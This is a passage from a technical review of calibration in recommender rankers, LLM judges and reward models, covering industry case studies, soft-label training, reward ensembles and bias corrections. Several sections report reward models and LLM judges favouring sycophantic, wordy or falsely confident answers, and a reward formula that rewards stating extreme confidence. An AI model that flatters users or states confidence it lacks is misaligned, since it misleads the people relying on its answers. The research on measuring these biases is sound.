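Without item features, the network fitted a single curve with a more flexible shape and did only slightly better than isotonic regression. Most of its advantage therefore came from the features, which also changed the ranking and raised the AUC.

A one-week live test on Kuaishou's video search compared uncalibrated predictions, predictions corrected with a smoothed form of isotonic regression, and the new network's predictions, each on 5% of users. The corrections applied to the probabilities that a user would click on a video, watch it for an effective length of time, or watch it for a long time. The platform combined these probabilities with other scores to rank the videos.

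Compared with smoothed isotonic regression, the network increased total watch time by 0.414%, effective views by 0.411% and the click-through rate by 0.170%. The company treats gains above 0.1% as significant. All groups used the same underlying ranking model, so only the calibration method varied. However, the network can reorder items within each prediction, so the gains could come from reordering rather than more accurate probabilities.

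Kuaishou ran both an uncalibrated group and a group with isotonic regression, but Bai, Zhang and colleagues publish only the network's gains over isotonic regression. Comparing the first two groups would have come much closer to isolating the effect of calibration. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two predictions, so it can change the final ranking only through the size of the probabilities in the combined score.

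### Text rankers and LinkedIn's calibration layer

Some newer search systems use a small language model to read the query and each candidate result, and this model can output a probability directly. For its job and people searches, LinkedIn asks the model whether a result is relevant and calculates the probability from the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" as the next word (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026, *Semantic Search At LinkedIn*).

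A larger language model grades results according to LinkedIn's relevance policy. Borisyuk and colleagues convert each grade into a number between 0 and 1 and train the small model to match it. Training on these soft labels instead of the original grades raised NDCG@10 in job search from 0.758 to 0.842.

Developers choose the fixed scale for the model's score. If relevance grades run from 0 to 4, a straight line turns a 3 into 0.75, while an S-shaped curve might turn it into 0.9. A model that learned either target perfectly would be calibrated to the chosen conversion, but its score might not match the share of people who find the result relevant.

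The same model also predicts actions such as connecting with someone or sending a message. Messages are so rare that ordinary training pushes their predicted probability towards zero. For each action, LinkedIn therefore trains only on searches where at least one result received that action. This made the predictions for rare actions about five times higher on average, with no significant change in ranking quality. But the predictions are now probabilities within those searches, not across all searches. If users send a message in one search out of 20, a 20% chance within those searches is a 1% chance overall.

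LinkedIn adds a calibration layer after the model to turn its scores into usable probabilities. The layer works like isotonic regression but also accounts for context. It produces one overall probability and 25 more, each for a different position on the results page. An auction can use these to estimate how often people would click the same result in first or tenth place.

Adding each result's position as an input raised the AUC for clicks in LinkedIn's job search from 0.670 to 0.710. A correction that kept the predictions in the same order couldn't have raised it. The gain comes from knowing the position, and people tend to click results near the top whatever they contain, so it doesn't show that LinkedIn became better at judging which jobs people prefer. Borisyuk and colleagues also report that the ratio of observed to predicted outcomes moved closer to 1, but they don't give the values.

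LinkedIn's new search system as a whole increased the number of daily active users by more than 1.2%. The system replaced both the retrieval and ranking models, and the company did not report a live test comparing results with and without the calibration layer.

### eBay's combination of two models

eBay ranks advertisements by the probability of a sale multiplied by the revenue from it. It had a pointwise model with calibrated sale probabilities and a pairwise model with a better order but no meaningful scale. Hallman (2026), in *Improving Pointwise Predictions with a Pairwise Ranker*, combined them with a small logistic regression:

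log-odds of final P = α × log-odds of pointwise P + β_r

Here r is the item's rank among about 100 candidates according to the pairwise model, and β_r is a fitted bonus or penalty for that rank. All ranks beyond 20 share one value of β_r. If α is 1 and the top rank has a bonus of 0.5, a sale probability of 5% becomes 8% for the top-ranked item.

The formula uses the pairwise model's ranks instead of its scores. This avoids the shift problem, since adding a constant to every score doesn't change the ranks. eBay can also retrain the pairwise model without matching the scale of its old scores. However, a narrow lead counts the same as a wide one.

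Hallman fitted the formula with a pointwise loss on past searches. Items higher on the page sell more often partly because of their position, so he first estimated the effect of position and then left it out of the final predictions. On past data, the combination had a 0.27% higher AUC than the pointwise model alone. One summary of calibration error across ten bins was about the same for both models, but the average percentage error was about 35% higher with the combination.

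Before this, eBay had ranked advertisements by multiplying powers of the two models' scores, which ordered them fairly well but didn't give a probability of sale. Hallman compares two live tests against that method. A two-week test used only an updated pointwise model, and a three-week test also used the new formula.

| Measure | Pointwise model alone | With the new formula |
|---|---|---|
| One measure of advertising revenue | +1.35% | +1.52% |
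| One measure of user engagement | −0.77% | +2.76% |
| Another measure of user engagement | −5.45% | +1.48% |
| Ranking quality | −1.10% | +0.47% |

The pointwise model alone put much more expensive items at the top, which raised advertising revenue but reduced clicks and sales. With the new formula, the top items were still more expensive than under the old method, but people clicked and bought more. Neither change had a clear effect on sitewide revenue. The two tests ran separately, so the difference between the columns only estimates the formula's effect.

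These findings are evidence against judging a ranking system by calibration alone. Replacing an uncalibrated ranking score with sale probabilities made the results worse for users when it also discarded the pairwise model's information about order. The new formula recovered that information, even though its average percentage error was higher than the pointwise model's.

eBay has not yet added a calibration layer after the new formula, but Hallman plans to test one. If that layer applied a single increasing curve, the order of the sale probabilities would stay the same and only their size would change. A live comparison with and without it would then measure the effect of calibration on the auction.

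## Can a model learn how many people would agree?

A preference model can learn what share of people prefer each of two options if its training data record the split instead of only the winner. In a test on two LLM judges, training on votes brought their predictions closer to the actual vote shares. But the votes came from a language model, so the test is weaker evidence that the method works with human preferences.

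### Soft labels

A soft label is the share of people who preferred an answer. If 70 of 100 people prefer A to B, the label for A is 0.7, and the training penalty becomes:

penalty = −0.7 × log P(A beats B) − 0.3 × log P(B beats A)

As the score gap between A and B grows, this penalty changes at a rate of P(A beats B) − 0.7. The penalty falls while the predicted probability is below 70% and rises above that, so it is lowest at exactly 70%, where the score gap is log(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85.

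*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) points out that preference datasets typically collapse several votes into one majority verdict, which discards the split. If the majority preferred A, the label for A is 1, and the penalty keeps falling as the gap between A's score and B's grows, however large it becomes.

Collecting more votes on each pair makes a model's estimate of agreement worse if the developer keeps only the majority verdict. When 70% of people prefer A, a model trained on single votes across many similar pairs can learn that 70% figure. But the majority of three votes favours A 78% of the time, and the majority of nine does so 90% of the time. A model that learned the nine-vote verdicts perfectly would be overconfident by 20 percentage points.

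### Training an LLM judge on votes

In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two LLM judges, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to write the probability that answer B is better than answer A. When each pair had several votes, they trained the judge to write the share of votes for B, such as 0.7. The training penalty treats the number as text, so it doesn't favor 0.6 over 0.1 for being closer to 0.7.

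When only one vote was available, they used reinforcement learning with this reward:

reward = 1 − (p − y)²

Here p is the probability the judge wrote, and y is 1 if the voter chose B and 0 otherwise. If 70% of voters would choose B, the judge gets the highest average reward by writing 0.7, even though every label is 0 or 1. The average reward is 0.79 for writing 0.7, compared with 0.75 for writing 0.5 and 0.70 for writing 1.

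All the votes came from the language model Gemini-2.5-Flash, which played a randomly chosen persona each time. Both methods used 50,000 votes. The vote-share method had ten votes on each of 5,000 pairs, and the reinforcement learning method had one vote on each of 50,000 pairs. The test used another 1,000 pairs with ten votes each.

| Judge | Method | Squared error against vote share | ECE | Agreement with majority |
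|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Next-word probabilities | 0.116 | 0.129 | 81% |
| Gemma | Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.083 | 81% |
| Gemma | Trained on vote shares | 0.097 | 0.097 | 83% |
| Gemma | Reinforcement learning on single votes | 0.076 | 0.088 | 87% |
| Qwen | Next-word probabilities | 0.178 | 0.210 | 74% |
| Qwen | Temperature scaling | 0.117 | 0.153 | 74% |
| Qwen | Trained on vote shares | 0.114 | 0.134 | 83% |
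| Qwen | Reinforcement learning on single votes | 0.089 | 0.102 | 86% |

Reinforcement learning gave the lowest squared error for both judges. For Gemma, temperature scaling gave the lowest ECE with far less work, although Li and colleagues write that their methods beat the alternatives on every measure. Training did improve Gemma's predictions of which answer the majority would prefer, which temperature scaling can't do.

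Even the lowest squared error, 0.076, corresponds to missing the vote share by about 28 percentage points. Chance variation in ten votes accounts for at most 0.025 of that 0.076.

Training also reduced position bias. Before training, Qwen gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of pairs, and reinforcement learning raised this to 90%. The training data contained every pair in both orders, with the label flipped.

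Because Gemini generated the votes for both training and testing, some of the improvement may come from learning Gemini's preferences. Li and colleagues also tested the judges on about 1,000 pairs from PandaLM, a dataset with three human votes per pair. The Gemma judge trained by reinforcement learning matched the human majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. That comparison leaves out the original Gemma, so it doesn't show how much the training helped. It also covers only the verdicts, not whether the probabilities matched the human vote shares.

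### Ranking comparisons by strength

Collecting several votes per pair is expensive, so *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) infers the strength of a preference from data that developers may already have, such as response times. People tend to choose faster when they strongly prefer one option. But comparing raw times across annotators is misleading, because a slow reader may take longer over an obvious choice than a fast reader takes over a close one. *ResponseRank* therefore compares times only within a group, such as the choices of one annotator, and uses only their order.

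Suppose an annotator makes three choices in 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds. ResponseRank ranks these comparisons from fastest to slowest and adds an imaginary comparison, with a score gap fixed at zero, in last place. It then applies the Plackett–Luce model to the ranking, using the reward model's score gap between the chosen and rejected answers as each comparison's score. The penalty is 1.84 if the three gaps are 1.7, 1.0 and 0.5, and rises to 3.27 if their order is reversed. The Bradley–Terry penalty would be the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on response times. For a group with only one comparison, ResponseRank reduces to the Bradley–Terry penalty.

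The model learns from the ranking which gaps should be larger than others, but not how large they should be. Doubling the correctly ordered gaps to 3.4, 2.0 and 1.0 lowers the penalty further, to 1.04, so a consistent ranking does not prevent overconfidence. Kaufmann and colleagues evaluate the gaps by their correlation with the true gaps, which also stays the same when every gap is scaled up by the same factor. A developer who wants probabilities would still need temperature scaling afterwards, though it should work better once the relative sizes of the gaps are right.

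In simulations with annotators who worked at different speeds, this correlation was between 0.50 and 0.53 with Bradley–Terry and between 0.56 and 0.68 with ResponseRank. ResponseRank was also one to four percentage points more accurate. When the researchers ranked all response times together, ignoring differences in annotators' speed, the correlation fell to between 0.33 and 0.42.

Response times worked poorly on real data from MultiPref, a dataset of chatbot answers that has four annotations per comparison and records how long each took. This may be because annotators also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices. Asking annotators whether their preference was slight or clear raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by only 0.6 points, which could be due to chance.

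Ranking comparisons by how many of the four annotators agreed raised accuracy by 3.0 points. It also matched the Bradley–Terry result with about 30% fewer pairs. However, this requires several votes per pair, which response times were supposed to make unnecessary. Kaufmann and colleagues did not train language models with these reward models. In simulated control tasks, their reward models generally led to better behaviour, but the differences were often within the margin of error.

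### A distribution of ratings for each answer

A single score cannot show that some people love an answer and others hate it. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead gives each answer a distribution over ratings from 1 to 9. The method has a language model read the prompt and one answer, takes the probability the model assigns to each digit from 1 to 9 as the next word, and rescales these probabilities to add up to one. The predicted probability that answer A beats answer B is the chance that a rating drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn independently from B's.

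This can represent preferences that defeat the Bradley–Terry model. In the earlier example with two short answers, A and B, and a long answer, C, 95% of people preferred A to B and 60% preferred either short answer to C. The following ratings reproduce all three figures exactly:

| Answer | Ratings |
|---|---|
| A | always 6 |
| B | 5 with probability 95%, 7 with probability 5% |
| C | 1 with probability 60%, 9 with probability 40% |

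The formula handles ties badly, though, because a tie counts as a win for neither answer. If two equally good answers are both certain to get a 6, the formula gives each a 0% chance of beating the other, when it should give 50%.

A model that can represent disagreement also may not learn to do so. Training uses one preference label per pair, and the penalty is lowest when every likely rating of the chosen answer is higher than every likely rating of the rejected one, so training still pushes the model towards certainty.

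A second version adds labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" for each answer. Training then steers good answers towards ratings of 7 to 9, normal ones towards 4 to 6 and bad ones towards 1 to 3, while still encouraging a wide gap between the chosen and rejected answers. On RewardBench, both versions had a lower ECE than the original language model, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
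|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 69.6% | 0.267 |
| Trained on preferences | 81.0% | 0.106 |
| Trained on preferences and quality labels | 90.9% | 0.052 |

The ECE here measures scale calibration, not agreement with vote shares. It groups the ratings into the three quality levels and compares them with labels that GPT-4o and people checked.

The quality labels halved the ECE, but they also cut the error rate from 19% to 9%, so the lower ECE may simply reflect fewer mistakes. However, accuracy at picking the preferred answer in a RewardBench pair fell from 91.3% to 88.9%.

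### Several reward functions instead of one

Even when the reward is perfectly calibrated, a language model trained on it may almost never give the answer a minority prefers. If a reward model scores A 0.85 above B, it correctly predicts that 70% of people prefer A, but best-of-n sampling picks A whenever both answers are available. If the language model is instead trained with a KL penalty and starts out equally likely to give either answer, it ends up giving A 70% of the time when the penalty's weight, beta, is 1, and 99.98% of the time when beta is 0.1.

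Halpern and colleagues propose an ensemble of reward functions that disagree in the same proportions as people do. With ten functions of equal weight, seven would score A higher and three would score B higher. Each function then trains its own language model. They call an ensemble ε-pairwise calibrated if

average of (predicted share − true share)² ≤ ε

where the predicted share for A is the total weight of the functions that score A above B. The average covers prompts and pairs of answers from the starting language model. An ε of 0.01 corresponds to a typical miss of 10 percentage points. This is stricter than ordinary calibration, because errors on different pairs cannot cancel out.

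A small set of reward functions can closely match the share of people who prefer one response to another. Suppose a developer picks k people at random and gives each person's reward function equal weight. If a share p of the population prefers A, the sample's share has an average squared error of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Some sample of k people must do at least as well as the average, so 1/(4ε) functions, rounded up, can achieve an average squared error of ε or less. For ε = 0.01, 25 functions are enough, however many people or prompts there are.

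The proof shows that a small ensemble exists, but nobody can observe these personal reward functions. Halpern and colleagues also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for one prompt with known vote shares, so there is almost certainly no efficient method that works in every case.

Another worry is that an ensemble might match the overall split by including extreme functions that almost everyone would reject. The paper measures a function's disagreement as the chance that it contradicts a random person about a random pair. A function is an outlier if

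disagreement > β × (lowest possible disagreement) + (β + 1) × √ε

for a chosen β of at least 2. Outliers can hold at most 1/(β − 1) of the ensemble's weight, and removing them leaves an ensemble with an error of at most (√ε + 1/(β − 1))².

This guarantee is weak when people often disagree. In a dataset of Reddit summaries, an average of 84% of annotators sided with the majority, so even the best function contradicts at least 16% of votes. With an ε of 0.0025 and a β of 4, only functions that contradict more than 89% of votes count as outliers. Removing these outliers could raise the typical miss from 5 points to as much as 38.

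Halpern and colleagues build an ensemble by training one reward model on soft labels, calculating how far its votes are from the observed shares, and training the next model on the remaining error. They refit all the weights after adding each model. They built ensembles of eight models from Llama-3-8B on four datasets. Three datasets had human votes, with an average of 3.5 to 7.6 annotators per pair, and the fourth used ten existing reward models as voters.

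On all four datasets, an ensemble of two to four models was enough to beat the best possible single reward function, and the gains levelled off at around six models. But in this comparison, the single function's preference counts as a unanimous vote. On a 70/30 pair, such a function has a squared error of at least 0.3² = 0.09, while predicting 50% would give 0.04. An ordinary reward model that reported 70% would have no error. The experiment therefore shows that an ensemble represents disagreement better than one hard vote, but not that it predicts better than a Bradley–Terry model trained on soft labels.

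The models in each ensemble ranked new answers differently, so they had not learned the same preferences. In the published examples, the answers they ranked highest differed mostly in tone and emphasis. The researchers compared these top-ranked answers instead of training a separate language model on each reward model.

Matching the population's split doesn't necessarily satisfy more people. If a system picks one of the ten language models at random for each user, 70% of users get A and 30% get B. Only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% get the answer they prefer, compared with 70% if everyone got A. An ensemble helps more if users can see several answers or choose the language model that suits them, and Halpern and colleagues suggest both.

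A model can also predict the correct share for every pair and still get the top-1 probabilities wrong. Suppose all six possible rankings of A, B and C are equally common, so every pair splits 50/50 and a third of people like B best. A model that gives equal weight to two reward functions, one ranking them A, B, C and the other C, B, A, matches every pair but predicts that nobody likes B best. A developer cannot detect this mistake from pairwise votes alone and would have to ask people to rank all three or pick their favourite.

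### Whose votes, and how many?

Ten votes per pair cost ten times as much as one, but developers may not need them. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, one vote on each of 50,000 pairs produced better judges than ten votes on each of 5,000. They plausibly attribute this to the greater variety of prompts, but the two groups of judges were also trained differently, so the experiment can't separate the effect of prompt variety from that of the training method.

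One vote per pair can be enough to compare ensembles. Halpern and colleagues prove that chance variation in the votes adds the same expected amount to every ensemble's squared error. For a 70/30 pair, it adds 0.21 with one vote and 0.021 with ten. Given enough pairs, the ensemble with the lower measured error is therefore likely to be closer to the true shares. To estimate how close, the developer needs at least two votes on some of the pairs. It would be sensible to spread most votes over different prompts and collect many votes per pair on a smaller set for testing.

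Collecting more votes don't help if the annotators' preferences differ from the users'. If 70% of annotators prefer A but only 40% of users do, a model that learns the annotators' split perfectly is 30 points off and favours the wrong answer. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two subject experts judged each comparison. If both experts prefer A and both crowdworkers prefer B, the soft label is 0.5, even for a product with hardly any expert users. A developer who knows the makeup of the users can weight the votes to match, but this corrects only for differences between the groups the developer has recorded. The experiments with these methods did not test whether the voters resembled the users of an actual product.

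Questions with one correct answer need labels from a reliable check, such as running the code or verifying the proof, rather than from vote shares. If 70% of people prefer a fluent but false answer, a perfectly calibrated preference model gives it a 70% chance of winning, and a developer who picks the likely winner will choose the false answer. Collecting more votes would make the estimate of that 70% more precise but wouldn't correct the choice.

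A judge trained on vote shares might also become worse at recognising correct answers. Li and colleagues tested this on JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. Their Gemma judge scored 46.6%, close to Gemini-1.5-pro's 44.6% and below GPT-4o's 50.9%. They conclude that the training preserved its performance, but without a score for the original Gemma, we can't tell whether performance fell, rose or stayed the same.

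## Does removing a reward model's biases improve its decisions?

Correcting a reward model for a bias, such as a preference for long answers, can improve both its choices between answers and the language models trained with it. Researchers often call this "reward calibration", but unlike temperature scaling, it can change which answer scores higher, so its successes are not evidence that more accurate probabilities help. The papers introducing four such methods report gains in accuracy, win rates or other measures, but none tests whether the predicted probabilities for individual pairs match how people's votes split.

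### Subtracting the effect of length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat each score as the sum of the answer's quality and a bonus that depends only on its length. To estimate the bonus, they fit a smooth curve to the scores of many answers, which gives the average score at each length. They then subtract the curve:

corrected gap = (r_A − r_B) − (c(length of A) − c(length of B))

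where c is the height of the curve. The method needs no human labels and no retraining.

Suppose answer A has 1,500 characters and a score of 2.6, and answer B has 600 characters and a score of 2.0. The gap of 0.6 gives A a 65% chance of winning. If answers score 1.8 on average at 1,500 characters and 0.7 at 600, the curve predicts a gap of 1.1 from length alone. Subtracting this leaves 0.6 − 1.1 = −0.5, so A's chance falls to 38% and B becomes the likelier winner.

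The correction changes both the order and the probabilities, and the new probabilities may be worse. If 65% of people prefer A, the original prediction is right and the corrected one is 27 points too low. Huang and colleagues did not measure the calibration of the preference probabilities.

On RewardBench, subtracting the curve raised the scores of 33 reward models by an average of 2.9 points. Five models got worse, by about one point at most. However, always picking the shorter answer is right 60% of the time on this benchmark, and 90% on its hardest chat questions, so some of the gain may come from the benchmark's bias towards short answers. Subtracting 1.4 times the curve, which makes reward models favour short answers, worked slightly better.

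Human votes are a better test. Huang and colleagues ranked chatbots with eight reward models and compared the results with rankings from Chatbot Arena. Against the latest Arena ranking they used, the correction raised the rank correlation for six reward models and lowered it for two, in one case from 0.868 to 0.822. Against a version of that ranking adjusted for answer length, it raised the correlation for all eight. The benefit therefore depends partly on whether voters' preference for longer answers counts as a bias.

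The researchers also trained language models with DPO. For each of about 60,000 prompts, a reward model scored five answers, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers became the chosen and rejected ones. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Language model and reward model | Before DPO | Original scores | Fixed length penalty | Curve subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
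| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 23.9% | 41.8% | 50.0% | 51.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, GRM | 23.9% | 41.0% | 48.4% | 50.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 47.0% | 62.8% | 67.5% | 69.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 47.0% | 63.2% | 66.3% | 70.5% |

The gains over the original reward scores are large, but deducting one point per 1,000 characters achieved 42% to 85% of them. DPO also lowered the average score on eight other benchmarks, and the correction only reduced this drop. In the last row, the average fell from 63.7 to 55.3 with the original reward scores and to 58.3 with the corrected ones.

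The reward models influenced DPO only by selecting the pairs, as in the experiment by Frick and colleagues. The results show that a better ranking of responses can produce a better language model, but they provide no evidence about whether better probabilities can.

### When length is a merit

The main objection to such corrections is that a longer answer may be better because it is more complete. The curve does not distinguish this merit from bias. In the example above, suppose that 0.7 of the 1.1 points reflect useful detail. The correction should then subtract only 0.4 from the gap, which leaves A ahead by 0.2. Subtracting all 1.1 points selects the wrong answer.

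Huang and colleagues assume that, on average, true quality does not depend on length. They acknowledge that this assumption fails for some prompts, such as those that ask for concise answers, and let developers subtract only a fraction of the curve. In the example, subtracting half the curve would leave A with a 51% chance. But developers can't determine the right fraction from the scores and lengths alone. They need human votes or other knowledge about the task.

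*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates the two explanations by testing LLM judges in two ways: padding an answer with filler, and cutting off part of a complete answer. Three judges favoured the padded answers, but they also picked the complete answer over the shortened one in 88% to 100% of cases, so their preference for length was partly bias and partly sound judgement. Claude slightly disfavoured padding and still picked the complete answer 96% of the time.

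*One Bias After Another* (2026) argues that length should make no difference to the scores of equally correct answers, but rejects the goal of making scores independent of length overall. On grade-school maths questions, where researchers can lengthen an answer without changing its correctness, an older reward model favoured wordy answers, but some newer ones penalised them.

Using a single curve for all prompts is also a problem because the zero point of the scores can differ between prompts. Suppose coding answers are long and score around 3, while answers to simple questions are short and score around 1. The curve then rises with length even if length doesn't affect how the reward model scores answers to the same prompt. Subtracting the curve would penalise the longer of two coding answers for a bias that does not exist.

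Mistakes in the correction can also grow during training. In one set of runs, *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) used a critic's score as the reward for a language model and varied the strength of the length correction. Answers became 35% shorter without the correction, but at full strength they became 34% longer and reached the length limit. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias can redirect training towards other biases, because reward models rely on several correlated features that each carry some information about quality.

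### Matching human win rates

Another approach uses human votes to set the size of the correction. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models overrate the answers of some language models. Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model trained on preferences, sometimes scored higher than models with much better Chatbot Arena ratings.

Arena ratings imply how often one model should beat another:

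expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((reference model's rating − model's rating) / 400))

A model rated 70 points below the reference model should win 40% of the time. Suppose a reward model scores its answer 2.0 higher than the reference model's on one prompt and 0.4 higher on another. The predicted win probabilities are then 88% and 60%, which average 74%. CHARM subtracts a single offset from the model's scores to bring this average down to 40%. Here the offset is 1.67, and the predictions become 58% and 22%, so the model now loses the second comparison. Zhu and colleagues relabelled pairs from 20,000 prompts this way and trained each reward model further on the new winners.

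CHARM changes both order and probabilities. It comes closer than the length correction to calibrating the probabilities, because it matches an average prediction to a human win rate. But 58% and 22% could both be wrong even though their average is right. The new training labels also record only the winner, so they discard the corrected probabilities. Zhu and colleagues measured how far predicted win rates between language models were from those implied by Arena ratings, not calibration on individual pairs of responses. The correction reduced this gap, including for two language models not used to fit it.

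Researchers corrected five reward models and tested them on RM-Bench, where the better answer often differs only subtly from the worse one. As a control, they trained each reward model on the same pairs, labeled with its original verdicts.

| Reward model | Mismatch before correction | Accuracy before training | Original verdicts | Corrected verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 0.64 | 69.9% | 70.0% | 71.5% |
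| FsfairX | 0.55 | 67.7% | 67.6% | 68.5% |
| Mistral | 0.53 | 64.7% | 65.2% | 65.2% |
| GRM | 0.51 | 67.9% | 68.4% | 69.0% |
| BTRM | 0.16 | 66.3% | 65.8% | 66.0% |

The corrected model scored 0.2 to 1.5 points higher than the control for four of the five models. BTRM's score fell slightly after the correction, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to its low initial mismatch. But the control's score fell further, so the extra training is a more likely cause than the correction.

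They also used the original and corrected Skywork models to choose pairs for DPO training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On IFEval, which checks whether answers obey instructions such as a word limit, the model scored 56.8% on the strictest measure before training, 56.2% after training with the original reward model and 57.7% after training with the corrected one. The last two results differ by only eight of IFEval's 541 prompts. As in the length experiment, DPO used only the order of the scores.

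CHARM addresses the objection about length by using human votes to determine how much the reward model overrates a model's answers, without assuming that any particular feature is bad. In the relabelled data, the ratio of chosen to rejected answers with emojis fell from 2.38 to 0.61, while the ratio for length barely changed. But applying a single offset to all of a model's answers also lowers the scores of its good ones, and could train the reward model to penalize emojis where people like them.

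It also assumes that an overall Arena rating applies to the prompts used for training, although a language model may be better at writing than at maths. The mismatch ranged from 0.32 for maths and reasoning to 0.89 for factual questions. Fitting a separate offset for each category raised Skywork's RM-Bench accuracy from 71.4% to 72.3%.

### Retraining on altered answers

Votes can also show how much people like a particular feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied length, structure such as lists, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote answers to 100 questions to add more of the feature, then rewrote them again to remove it. Comparing these two versions avoids mistaking a side effect of rewriting for an effect of the feature. Three people judged each pair.

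Four reward models favoured the longer version in 60% of pairs on average, while the human majority did so in 34%. For jargon, the figures were 48% and 21%. Three LLM judges favoured sycophantic answers in about 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

The paper's "miscalibration rate" is the share of pairs where the model and the human majority pick different answers. The rate doesn't account for confidence, so a wrong choice made with 51% confidence counts as much as one made with 99%. It also includes noise from the votes. If 60% of people prefer one answer, a majority of three will favour the other 35% of the time, so even a model that always picks the more popular answer would have a "miscalibration rate" of 35% on such pairs. For length, annotators agreed with the majority only 72% of the time on average. Random choices between two answers would give 75%, although the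 comparison is rough because annotators could also call a tie.

To reduce the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, added it to the rejected answer and retrained the reward models. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for the disagreement with people.

| Feature | Change in how often models favour it | Change in disagreement with people |
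|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would explain, and the authors cast the human votes on vagueness. RewardBench scores hardly changed. Retraining changed the ranking of some answers and presumably the probabilities too, but the study did not measure probability calibration or train a language model with the new reward models.

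The votes show whether people consider a feature a merit, but the retraining does not use them. It always puts the feature in the rejected answer, even if people like it. Before retraining, the reward models favoured structured answers about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers less often. Reducing both tendencies therefore moved the models further from people's preferences. The rejected answer was also the worse one before GPT-4o changed it, so these pairs do not isolate the feature's effect.

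### Rewards for sounding confident

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that reward models favour answers that state high confidence, even when the answers are wrong and the confidence is misleading. They added a confidence score from 0 to 10 to the end of answers from RewardBench. Given two copies of the same rejected answer with different scores, a reward model built on Llama-3-8B favoured the copy with the higher score 94% of the time.

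Their first remedy, PPO-M, retrains the reward model to give higher scores to high confidence after chosen answers and to low confidence after rejected ones. The retrained model scored the more confident copy of a rejected answer higher only 38% of the time, and its accuracy on answers without a confidence score stayed at about 82%. This ties confidence to quality instead of removing its influence, which is a better response to the objection than a blanket penalty. But a rejected answer may still be correct, so where datasets had quality scores, Leng and colleagues kept only pairs with a large difference in quality.

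The second remedy, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward during training. With their settings, the formula simplifies to

reward = m + 2s × (r − m)

where r is the answer's score without the confidence statement, m is a running average of recent scores and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If m is 2, an answer with a score of 3 earns 3.8 at 90% confidence and 2.4 at 20%. An answer with a score of 1 earns 0.2 and 1.6. The order can change as well, since a score of 2.5 at 90% confidence earns 2.9, more than a score of 3 at 20%.

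This formula does not reward accurate confidence. A chatbot maximizes its expected reward by stating 100% when its expected score is above the running average and 0% when it is below. Stating 70% is never better, whereas it can be the best answer under the squared-error reward used to train LLM judges on single votes. The formula also uses the running average to compare scores across prompts, although a reward model's zero point can differ between them.

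Leng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B with PPO and measured ECE on six sets of questions. Here, ECE measures the gap between the chatbot's stated confidence and how often its answers are correct. The study did not test the reward model's preference probabilities. The table shows four of the results for Llama-3-8B when it reasoned before answering.

| Questions | PPO: ECE | Accuracy | PPO-M: ECE | Accuracy | PPO-C: ECE | Accuracy |
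|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 0.257 | 73.9% | 0.191 | 77.0% | 0.155 | 76.4% |
| Common sense | 0.177 | 73.6% | 0.156 | 73.5% | 0.117 | 71.9% |
| Common misconceptions | 0.473 | 41.1% | 0.428 | 43.7% | 0.329 | 46.8% |
| Professional knowledge | 0.431 | 46.4% | 0.433 | 44.2% | 0.380 | 43.5% |

PPO-C lowered the ECE on all four, and PPO-M on three. But stated confidence was still a poor guide to which answers were right. On the maths questions, the chance that a right answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one (the AUC) rose only from 0.52 to 0.55 with PPO-M and 0.56 with PPO-C. On the common-sense questions, it fell from 0.63 to 0.58 with PPO-M and 0.60 with PPO-C. Much of the improvement in ECE may therefore come from lower confidence overall.

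Unlike DPO, PPO uses the size of the scores. But PPO-M and PPO-C change both the size and the order of the scores, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two changes. General answer quality stayed almost the same. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions, Llama-3-8B scored 14.6 with ordinary PPO, 14.1 with PPO-M and 13.7 with PPO-C. Mistral-7B scored 10.5, 9.9 and 11.4, respectively.

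## Can a whole predicted ranking be recalibrated?

A developer can recalibrate a whole ranking only in special cases. For example, dividing all scores by a single temperature corrects a Plackett–Luce model that overstates every score gap by the same factor. But correcting pairwise probabilities does not, in general, correct the probabilities of whole rankings. It is usually more practical to correct only the probability needed for a decision, such as the chance that an answer is the best of its set.

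Thies and colleagues (ICML 2026) set out what calibration can mean in label ranking, where a model predicts how a person will order a fixed set of items, such as political parties, and gives each possible order a probability. The number of possible orders grows quickly, from 6 for three items to 720 for six and about 1.3 trillion for fifteen.

### Four kinds of ranking calibration

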